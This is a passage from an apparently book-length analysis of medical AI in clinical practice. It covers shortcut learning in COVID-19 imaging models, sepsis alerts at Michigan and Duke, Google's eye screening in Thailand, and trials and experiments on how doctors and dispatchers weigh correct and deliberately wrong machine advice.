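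A common fault was excluding patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose 100 people are admitted, and after three weeks 20 have died, 40 have gone home and 40 are still on the ward. A study that drops the last group will put the death rate at about 33%. The true rate could be between 20% and 60%, depending on what happens to those 40 people. A model trained on the other 60 patients would also learn little about long illnesses.

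Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) focused on X-rays and CT scans in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They selected 62 of 2,212 papers for detailed review and concluded that none of the models in them had potential clinical use.

Some of these models could succeed by using a shortcut, a feature that separates the groups in the data but has nothing to do with the disease. Scans of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers combined images from several public collections. One popular collection of images without COVID-19 came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A model could tell the two groups apart by ribcage size. It would do very well on further images from the same collections but classify nearly every adult in an emergency department as infected.

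DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) that models do learn such shortcuts. They trained detectors on similar public images and examined which parts of each image influenced the result. The detectors relied partly on text and position markers that radiographers place near the edge of an X-ray. These markers differ between hospitals. The detectors' accuracy dropped sharply on images from other hospitals.

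A radiologist would soon distrust a tool that diagnosed every adult with COVID-19, so human review could catch such an obvious shortcut. A partial shortcut is harder to notice, because a tool that uses both the lungs and the markers will often be right, and a radiologist who sees only the answer cannot tell which of the two produced it. Developers can prevent the problem more easily by checking where their images came from before training.

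### What staff do with an alert

A test on old records can set an upper limit on how much an alert could help. At a threshold of 6, the original Epic model could not have hastened treatment for the 1,709 Michigan patients it failed to flag, however attentive the staff were. But the records cannot show how many of the 183 patients who were flagged but not treated in time would have received antibiotics sooner in response to an alert. That depends on whether staff read the alert, believe it and act on it.

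Studies of the model in use are more favourable than the Michigan test. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) reports that patients whose physicians received the alerts got antibiotics faster and spent fewer days in hospital. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of death from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after their hospital introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues consider this result prone to bias. The hospital identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign that makes staff more alert to sepsis may lead them to diagnose milder cases. This would lower the death rate even if nobody received better care.

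Such results do not contradict the AUC of 0.63. An alert with mediocre accuracy can still help if it prompts a busy doctor to order antibiotics she had been meaning to order. It may also be better than what the hospital used before. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic says that its model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, a simple checklist of signs of inflammation, while detecting more of the patients with sepsis. This is the vendor's own analysis, but a hospital choosing between the two needs that comparison more than the AUC of either.

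Patient records become harder to interpret once staff can see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which count towards the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself makes the patient more likely to be recorded as a sepsis case and the alert to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although sepsis rates at their four sites did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. Conversely, if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient may not meet the definition, and the hospital will then count a useful alert as a false alarm.

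## Observation in clinics: Google's eye screening in Thailand and a sepsis tool at Duke

Hospital records show what staff did but rarely why, so researchers at Google and at Duke University in North Carolina went into clinics to watch nurses work with AI and ask them about it. Google's tool checks photographs for eye disease. It graded them about as well as specialists did, but commentators often cite it as medical AI that failed outside the laboratory. Duke's tool, Sepsis Watch, warns of sepsis. The hospital kept using it even though about four in five of its high-risk warnings were false.

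### Eye screening in Thailand before the AI

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early detection and treatment can usually prevent this. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. The country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). To meet the target, each specialist would have had to assess 13,500 patients a year.

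Nurses photographed patients' eyes during check-ups and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Much of that time was spent batching images and waiting for replies, according to Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. A nurse looked at each image first. If it seemed normal, she usually emailed it in a batch covering several weeks of patients, and the ophthalmologist replied one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent suspicious images by instant message instead and heard back within days, occasionally within hours.

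The nurses were therefore already doing a kind of triage. Most felt able to tell whether a patient had retinopathy but not how severe it was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said. The system was slowest for patients whose disease the nurse had overlooked, because their images waited in the batch with those of healthy patients.

### Eleven clinics

Google developed its model on retinal images from the United States and India, according to *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a critique of AI projects in poorer settings. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk et al., 2018) reported an external validation on Thai patients, which compared the model with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. Google put the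 model's accuracy above 90% and said it could return a result in under ten minutes, so a patient might learn the answer before going home.

Emma Beede, a user-experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months. They interviewed nurses and watched them carry out the screening. Google was studying its own product, which gave it a reason to play down problems, but it published several.

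First, nurses often photographed dozens of patients an hour in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing the rejected ones.

The second was the internet connection, because the software ran on remote computers. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. If a nurse uploads one picture of each eye, one after the other, each patient takes two to three minutes, so she can screen only 20 to 30 patients an hour even if nothing goes wrong. One nurse described a slower pace, saying that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

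Third, after a rejection, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or did not own a car. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that concern about the time, cost and travel led some nurses to discourage patients from joining the study. These nurses were using contextual judgement at the only point where they had any control. Their choices may have affected the accuracy study that Google was running alongside the fieldwork, because patients who would have found a referral hardest were probably less likely to take part.

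### How a cautious rule produced needless referrals

Two precautions together caused the referrals. When an image was blurred or had dark areas, the system withheld a result rather than risk a wrong one. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google's account of the fieldwork, explains that such faults can hide parts of the eye that the system needs to examine. The study's protocol then sent every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist, because such an image does not rule out disease.

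Neither precaution costs anybody a journey in the laboratory. Developers can leave ungradable images out of the test, as the 2018 comparison did.

Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a hypothetical clinic for screening, 80 of them have sight-threatening disease, and the system rejects 200 patients' images, whether or not the patients are ill. Of the 800 patients it grades, 64 have the disease. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 58 of them, and it also flags 37 healthy patients by mistake. Its accuracy on those 800 is about 95%. But the clinic refers everyone whose image is flagged or rejected, which makes 295 referrals. Of these, 221 are needless, and 184 of those come from rejected images. A more accurate disease detector would hardly reduce those 184 referrals, though better lighting might.

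The nurses had information that could have prevented some of these trips. They could see that the room was dark, which is a reason to retake the picture rather than a sign of eye disease. They knew which patients had travelled far. They also believed that many rejected images showed healthy eyes and the follow-up appointments were unnecessary.

The nurses may have been wrong about some of those eyes, particularly as most could not grade severity. Interviews cannot establish how often a rejected image that looked healthy to a nurse came from a healthy patient. That would require properly examining everyone whose image the system rejected. Observation is much better for tracing how a dim room leads to a dark photograph, an automatic referral and a lost day's pay. A database of screening results would probably record only that the image was ungradable.

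Google changed the protocol during the research. Eye specialists began reviewing the ungradable images alongside the patients' medical records, which the software did not have, and deciding whether a visit was necessary. Previously, these patients had been referred automatically. The reviews took up some of the specialist time that the AI was supposed to save. If Thailand met its screening target and a fifth of the patients had an ungradable image, each of the 200 specialists would have about 2,700 of these cases a year, which is a heavy load but much lighter than the 13,500 they would have if they reviewed every patient.

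### What the nurses gained

The same fieldwork found that the system was fast when it worked, so a nurse could refer a patient with signs of disease without waiting for a specialist's reply. Beede told MIT Technology Review that the tool made one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, "unstoppable". Patients cared more about how the visit would go than about whether a person or a computer read their images.

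Nurses told Beede and colleagues that they expected to learn from the system by comparing its assessments with their own. They also hoped to use it as evidence for their readings, which several were frustrated that doctors dismissed. "They don't believe us," said one, and another thought the system "could confirm what we already know".

This second hope is understandable, but it could make human calibration worse. A doctor who ignores a nurse's reading until the software agrees with it gives her judgement no weight of its own. He may side with the software when she disagrees with it and is right, which is when her knowledge of the patient matters most.

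### The accuracy study

Two years later, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) published the results of the parallel study in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. They followed patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand from December 2018 to March 2020 and analysed 7,651 of them. The system gave its reading and referral advice immediately, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. The investigators judged both against a panel of three American specialists, using a sample of the patients.

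The figures below are for vision-threatening disease. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader correctly leaves unflagged.

| Measure | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The difference in overall accuracy could have been due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity probably was not. Out of every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the system missed about 9 and the specialists missed about 15.

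The fieldwork and the accuracy study overlapped in time and describe largely the same deployment, so they don't show a failure in 2020 that Google had fixed by 2022. They address different questions. The accuracy study measured whether the system recognised disease. A system can do that well in a clinic where the queue barely moves and many patients leave with a referral they don't need, because neither problem makes a correct reading wrong.

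The later data also partly reflect what the observers saw. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, but this total combines retinopathy, swelling in the central retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph. According to a 2026 review of AI eye screening in Retinal Physician, the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in Thailand. If that range reflects differences between sites, the software's usefulness depended heavily on the lighting, the camera or the operator.

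The specialists checking the software missed more disease than it did, so their effect as a safeguard depends on whose reading prevails when they disagree with it. If the clinic refers a patient whenever either reader sees disease, the combined sensitivity is at least 91.4%, but there are more false alarms. Letting a specialist cancel the software's referral gives the human more authority but misses more patients, because the combined sensitivity then cannot exceed 84.8%. Specialists might still catch some rare and serious software error that an average over many patients would hide.

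*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a comment published with the results, accepted the accuracy figures but called the benefits for care "implied but unproven". Nobody had yet shown, for example, that an immediate result made patients more likely to attend a referral, or that the system saved specialists' time. The comment also pointed out that the graders already working in the Thai programme are not retina specialists, so using them to check the software would be cheaper but might be less accurate than the arrangement in the study. A correct referral also does little good if no specialist is available to treat the patient.

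### Is "failure" the right word?

Some early readers of the fieldwork thought Google's eye screening in Thailand was a failure. *AI in the "Real World"* blames "failures" on a poor understanding of how the clinics worked, and argues that Google could have prevented the oversights by drawing on the knowledge of nurses and patients. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes more mildly that the technology was not yet working well in production.

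The criticism is partly fair, since a morning in one of these clinics with a camera and a slow connection could have revealed some of the problems. But Google found them through this fieldwork, before any wide release and with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision. Michael Abramoff, who ran a company developing a competing system, praised Google for examining how clinics really work. Google said it had learned to involve nurses and patients from the start, train systems for differences in lighting, and test in real clinics before deploying widely. The team then began design workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists at the next sites.

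Google also continued with the product. In October 2024 it licensed the model to Forus Health and AuroLab in India and to Perceptra in Thailand, as Hagen reports in *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. The partners set a goal of six million free screenings over ten years and still had to obtain local regulatory approval. Spread evenly, that would be 600,000 screenings a year across both countries, less than a quarter of the 2.7 million a year that Thailand's target implied. The licences and the goal are not evidence that fewer people are going blind.

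More recent research on other systems is more encouraging about automated eye screening, though products differ greatly. Retinal Physician describes a 2025 study that tested eight European-approved systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. All eight detected at least 95.8% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. But among people with no visible retinopathy, the false-alarm rate ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% across products. In a national programme that sends every flagged patient to a human grader, the best system would reduce the graders' caseload by 77% and the worst by only 26%.

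The same review cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. All of those offered AI screening during their ordinary appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. This supports the Thai project's central assumption that patients benefit from getting the test and the result in one visit. It also suggests that needless referrals can do harm, because many people who receive one may never go. However, the trial did not test Google's system, and its completion rates do not show whether screening saved anyone's sight.

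The first referral procedure and the working conditions at some clinics can fairly be called failures. The word does not fit the model's ability to recognise disease, and it is too early to apply it to the product as a whole, because its effect on patients' sight has not been established. The case most resembles those of tools that work in tests but not in use, although here the developer observed the tool in use and changed the procedure. Missing human judgement explains the needless referrals reasonably well, since a person with the medical record could prevent them, but it does not explain the slow uploads.

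### Sepsis Watch at Duke

An earlier automated alert at Duke University Hospital popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, and the alert did not improve patients' outcomes. Doctors and engineers began work on a replacement in 2016 by asking what was going wrong with sepsis care, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019).

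The clinicians answered that staff usually recognised sepsis but failed to complete the treatment, which involves dozens of steps in six hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports figures from before the launch that fit this view. Among 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department, 90% had a blood culture within three hours, but only 62% had antibiotics and 51% had both of these and a lactate test.

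Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, a deep learning model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, medications and medical history. Patients with a score above 60% appear on a tablet as red cards, and patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear as black cards. The tablet belongs to a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, who looks after deteriorating patients throughout the building. She is not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis herself. She calls the emergency doctor about every red or black card, and moves the card to a treatment page only if the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment. She then tracks the remaining steps on that page.

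The model's positive predictive value at the red threshold was 20%, not much better than the 12% that researchers in Michigan measured for the Epic Sepsis Model, and the two figures rest on different definitions of sepsis. About seven patients had red cards on an average day, and only one or two of them would turn out to have sepsis. The tools differed more in who dealt with the false alarms. At Duke, one trained nurse received the alarms, which the team had capped at four an hour, and the doctors got a phone call from a colleague.

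Sepsis Watch also shares a weakness with Epic's original model. The Duke team included antibiotics and lactate tests among the model's inputs because they improved performance, so its AUC of 0.94 on later patients at the same hospital may partly reflect doctors already suspecting sepsis. This matters less for a tool meant to make sure treatment gets finished.

### Why the researchers call it repair

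The telephone call was the difficult part. Rapid response nurses, who had previously had little contact with emergency doctors, were now phoning them about patients whom the doctors had examined and the nurses had not. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. When they asked why the software had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm", she says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The developers had given up explainability in exchange for better predictions.

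The nurses solved this themselves by reading the patient's full record before calling, so that they could describe the case and answer questions. The design team had not planned this step. It gave doctors details that the score lacked. A doctor will not usually start treatment because of a number alone, but may do so after hearing about a rising heart rate and a recent infection. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, nurses also used what they knew about colleagues' schedules and took care over how they worded warnings to more senior people.

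Elish and Watkins call this work "repair" in *Repairing Innovation*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. New technology is supposed to disrupt old habits, but in their view it also breaks things that people depend on, such as an understanding of who may question whose decision. Somebody has to repair these relationships before the technology can function. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, and Elish and Watkins argue that such work is easily overlooked because people credit innovation to those who build the model. A hospital that buys the same software without giving nurses time to read records and make calls does not reproduce the arrangement that worked at Duke.

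Some repairs required changes to the system itself. At first, the rapid response nurse gave treatment reminders to a charge nurse to relay to the bedside nurse. This did not work well, so the rapid response nurse began calling the bedside nurse directly. The developers also removed a feature in the first version of the software that could hide a patient for 12 hours, so that every patient stayed visible.

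Duke estimated that this work took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the students and trainees who helped. In the month before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week just building relationships between departments.

### Did the nurses learn when to trust it?

Sendak, Futoma and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and "re-calibrated over time". If so, this is a rare example of human calibration improving in ordinary practice. The evidence included 27 interviews, more than 30 hours of observation and records of how clinicians used the tool. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist with independent funding, contributed to it.

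The claim is plausible, since nurses who read the record and then hear the doctor's verdict get feedback on every call. But it isn't backed by a count of how often staff accepted wrong warnings in the first month and later. Reading the record could also mislead nurses. A nurse who already knows the score is high may look for findings that justify it, and very ill patients usually have some.

Most of what is known about the project comes from people with a stake in it. The developers helped write the two papers, Elish co-wrote both, and Duke had licensed the model to a company in July 2019. The writers were candid about the difficulties but considered the project a success. The failed alert at the same hospital offers a partial comparison, but it doesn't show how much the nurses contributed, because Duke changed the model, the recipient of the warnings, the training and the management at the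 same time.

The implementation study contains no data on whether patients did better. The team registered a trial with completion of the recommended treatment as its main outcome and deaths among the secondary ones. It chose to compare patients before and after the launch, partly because a small group of intensively trained nurses could not easily use the tool for some patients and ignore what they had learned from it when treating others. The weakness of that design is that sepsis care at Duke might have improved without Sepsis Watch, because the federal government had begun requiring hospitals to report how well they followed the treatment guidelines and was publishing its assessments. The team proposed a later trial that would randomly assign whole hospital sites.

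## Trials and experiments on how people weigh machine advice

To find out whether people like the Duke nurses can judge when to trust a machine, researchers need to compare staff who see its advice with staff who don't, or staff who get good advice with staff who get bad advice. They have been making such comparisons for about twenty years, first with software already in use and later in experiments where they planted errors.

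### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening was the first large test of whether doctors do better with software than alone. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist decides whether each mark deserves attention. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, and in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The cost exceeded $400 million a year.

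This software predates the deep learning in current tools, so its accuracy is now only of historical interest, but how radiologists used its marks is still informative.

Early tests on collected cases looked promising. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. In 31 of the cases, the mammogram had originally been read as normal, but the woman was later found to have cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women for further tests in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer, so most of the radiologists' work with it was dismissing false marks.

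A quarter of the women in that set had cancer, compared with about five in every 1,000 at an ordinary screening clinic. If the same changes held at the clinic, radiologists would find one more cancer and recall about 140 more healthy women for every 2,000 women screened.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* summarises a study by Fenton and colleagues of CAD in practice. The study used records from 43 American screening facilities between 1998 and 2002, seven of which adopted CAD during that time. At those seven, the share of women recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies increased by almost 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened after the change had cancer, too few to rule out chance. Even if the gain was real, it would amount to about one more cancer found and 170 more recalls for every 5,500 women. That is close to what the early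 test implied for a population in which cancer is rare, but a quarter of the cases in that test were cancer, so its percentages made the trade-off look much better than it was.

A 2015 study by Constance Lehman's group addressed two possible objections to the earlier findings on CAD, that many of the images were on film and that the radiologists were still learning to use the software. The study used digital mammograms from 323,973 women, as AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD* reports. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

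One of her group's results suggests that CAD did harm, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it brought no benefit. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it, which would be a fall in sensitivity from roughly 87% to 78%. But the confidence interval almost included no difference, and the mammograms were not randomly assigned. The typical radiologist in this subgroup used CAD for 93% of readings, so the few readings without it may have been unusual.

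These studies recorded only final readings, so they cannot show why CAD did not help. Radiologists may have searched less carefully where the software left no mark, which would be automation bias. Or they may have seen so many false marks that they also dismissed the true ones.

### The Copenhagen dispatchers

When somebody's heart stops outside a hospital, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise this from what the caller says, then talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a model during emergency calls in Copenhagen, Denmark, between September 2018 and December 2019. It transcribed the speech and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main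 screen. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave no reason for its alerts.

Across 169,049 calls, the model identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics. Whenever the model classified a call as a suspected arrest, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The main comparison covers the 654 of these calls that were actual arrests and met the trial's other conditions.

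| Confirmed cardiac arrests | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

Each of these differences could be due to chance. In the last row, dispatchers who could see the alert recognised the arrest only two seconds faster than those who could not. If they had acted immediately on every correct alert, they would have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner and caught 22 that they missed despite the alert on their screens.

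The trial could hardly have found a large benefit, though. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, based on the gap between the model and the dispatchers in earlier recordings. But the comparison included only calls that the model had flagged. These cardiac arrests were also easier for people to recognise, and dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of them. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points, less than the trial was designed to detect. The observed difference of 2.6 points is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven, so the alerts may have helped even though the change was not significant.

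The dispatchers were also not obviously wrong to be sceptical. More than four in five alerts were false, about the same proportion as the high-risk warnings at Duke, and that rate is likely to cause alert fatigue. But nearly two thirds of the false alerts came from calls that received the full emergency response anyway, presumably because the patient had another serious problem, which made these alerts less of a burden. Obeying every alert would have sent out 1,519 more emergency ambulances, an increase of 2.7%, and caught 54 more arrests across both groups. Many health services would accept 28 ambulance journeys for each additional arrest, but no dispatcher could have worked out that ratio from a single call. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given the dispatchers more training, and telling them this ratio might have been a good way to start.

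### Advice that was wrong on purpose

CAD and the Copenhagen model gave advice in real work, where nobody controlled when it was wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues chose the advice themselves. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the category suggested for each image came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

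The last column below is calculated from the other two. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right (28 images) | Correct when it was wrong (12 images) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

People usually cite the middle column as proof of automation bias, and even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong. The overall scores reflect even worse on human calibration. Two of the three groups would have scored higher by accepting all the advice. They departed from it on about a fifth of the images where it was right, and failed to correct it on most of those where it was wrong. The most experienced group scored only about one point higher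 than it would have by accepting all the advice.

These numbers may not apply in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that the radiologists were responding to a pretend AI rather than a deployed product, and that its error rate was high. The two columns also come from different images. If the 12 images with wrong advice were harder to read, some of the gap would have appeared without any advice.

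*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that avoids that last problem because its nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience therefore protected readers completely here and only partly in mammography, although three or so readers in each group is weak evidence for either claim.

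The effect may not be specific to machines. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors who received inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. The result was the same whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human colleague. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of ignoring a confident second opinion.

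### Why explanations did not help

A natural remedy is for the AI to show its reasons, so that a doctor can reject a conclusion based on bad ones. American regulators have asked developers for this transparency. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

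Each clinician read written cases of patients whose lungs were failing and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Two cases came with no AI prediction, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

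| Advice | Change in accuracy, no heatmap | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. Heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, which could be due to chance. The confidence interval includes recoveries of up to seven points, so heatmaps may have a modest benefit, but the experiment rules out a full recovery.

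This failure occurred even though the heatmaps revealed the model's fault. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. To use such a heatmap, a clinician who sees colour over the ribs and spine has to know that the colour marks the areas that influenced the prediction, infer that the model was responding to bone rather than the lung behind it, realise that thin bones are a sign of age, and conclude that the model has treated a sign of age as a sign of pneumonia. Then she has to discard the prediction and make the diagnosis herself, which is the hard task she wanted help with. If she stops at any step, the heatmap does not help her correct the error. Jabbour said that the clinician must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

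A heatmap also cannot explain a reading as a colleague would, because it shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's output, not how they did so. When the highlighted area is on the lung, a correct reading and a mistaken one may look identical, so a heatmap can expose only errors that come from relying on the wrong part of the image.

Without heatmaps, accurate advice added an average of 2.9 points per case and biased advice subtracted 11.3, so the tool does more good than harm only if the bias affects fewer than about one case in five. If 80-year-olds are rare among its patients, a hospital still comes out ahead on average, even though the tool leaves those patients worse off.

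Better explanations may do more. However, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research and finds that explanations and displays of uncertainty often help in one setting but have inconsistent effects across studies. The used-car experiment described earlier, in which people followed an AI more often without becoming better at spotting its errors, is consistent with this finding.

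### Doctors who used too little of the advice

So far people have mostly followed machines too readily, but the Copenhagen dispatchers missed cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. A joint statement from five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, lists both automation bias and "algorithmic aversion", the rejection of a machine's information, as dangers. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a senior radiologist who advised the researchers observed that many colleagues had had bad experiences with CAD and might distrust newer AI as a result.

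Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much weight radiologists give to an AI's prediction. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's probabilities did not on average, because confident predictions helped and uncertain ones made the assessments worse.

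The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

The second mistake amounts to counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with a cough and fever have pneumonia. A hazy patch appears on the X-rays of 16 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. Half of the 32 patients with the patch have pneumonia, so a radiologist who sees it should put the probability of pneumonia at 50%.

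Now an AI flags the same X-ray. It is as accurate as she is, flagging 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 20% of those who don't. If she treats the flag as independent evidence, she will expect the AI to flag about 13 of the 16 ill patients and three of the 16 others, and will raise her estimate to 80%. But if the AI is reacting to the same patch, it would have flagged all 32 patients, so its agreement adds no information and the right estimate is still 50%.

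Suppose she also has a general distrust of machines, so she moves only part of the way, to 67%. If the AI's estimate is based only on the same patch she saw, 67% is too high. If it is based on something real that she overlooked, and that evidence is independent of hers, the right answer is 80% and 67% is too low. The same habit produces both errors, so urging her to trust the AI more would correct the second and enlarge the first. She needs to know whether the AI's evidence overlaps with her own, and a probability alone does not show that.

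A doctor who moves partway towards every AI suggestion gains less than she should from the good ones and still loses accuracy from the bad ones. This helps to explain why some radiologists gave AI too little weight while others, in the mammography experiment, made errors by following it. The same doctor can therefore both underuse and overuse AI, and may do both through the same behaviour.

### Wrong advice from language models

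A language model's fluent paragraphs might persuade people more than the categories, marks or numbers that the tools in these experiments gave. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

There is now some evidence that doctors follow incorrect advice from language models, though not that they do so more readily. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, a model since superseded. They were free to ignore the advice and use their normal sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic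 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered advice.

The loss is smaller than the one in mammography, partly because it is an average that includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the three with faulty advice would be about twice as large, or 23 points.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw a language model's estimates of breast cancer risk, some of which contradicted the true findings. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and, separately, what to do next for the patient. Wrong estimates had no clear effect on the categories but significantly worsened the management decisions. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had named the correct category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the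 wrong estimate. The opposite, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3%.

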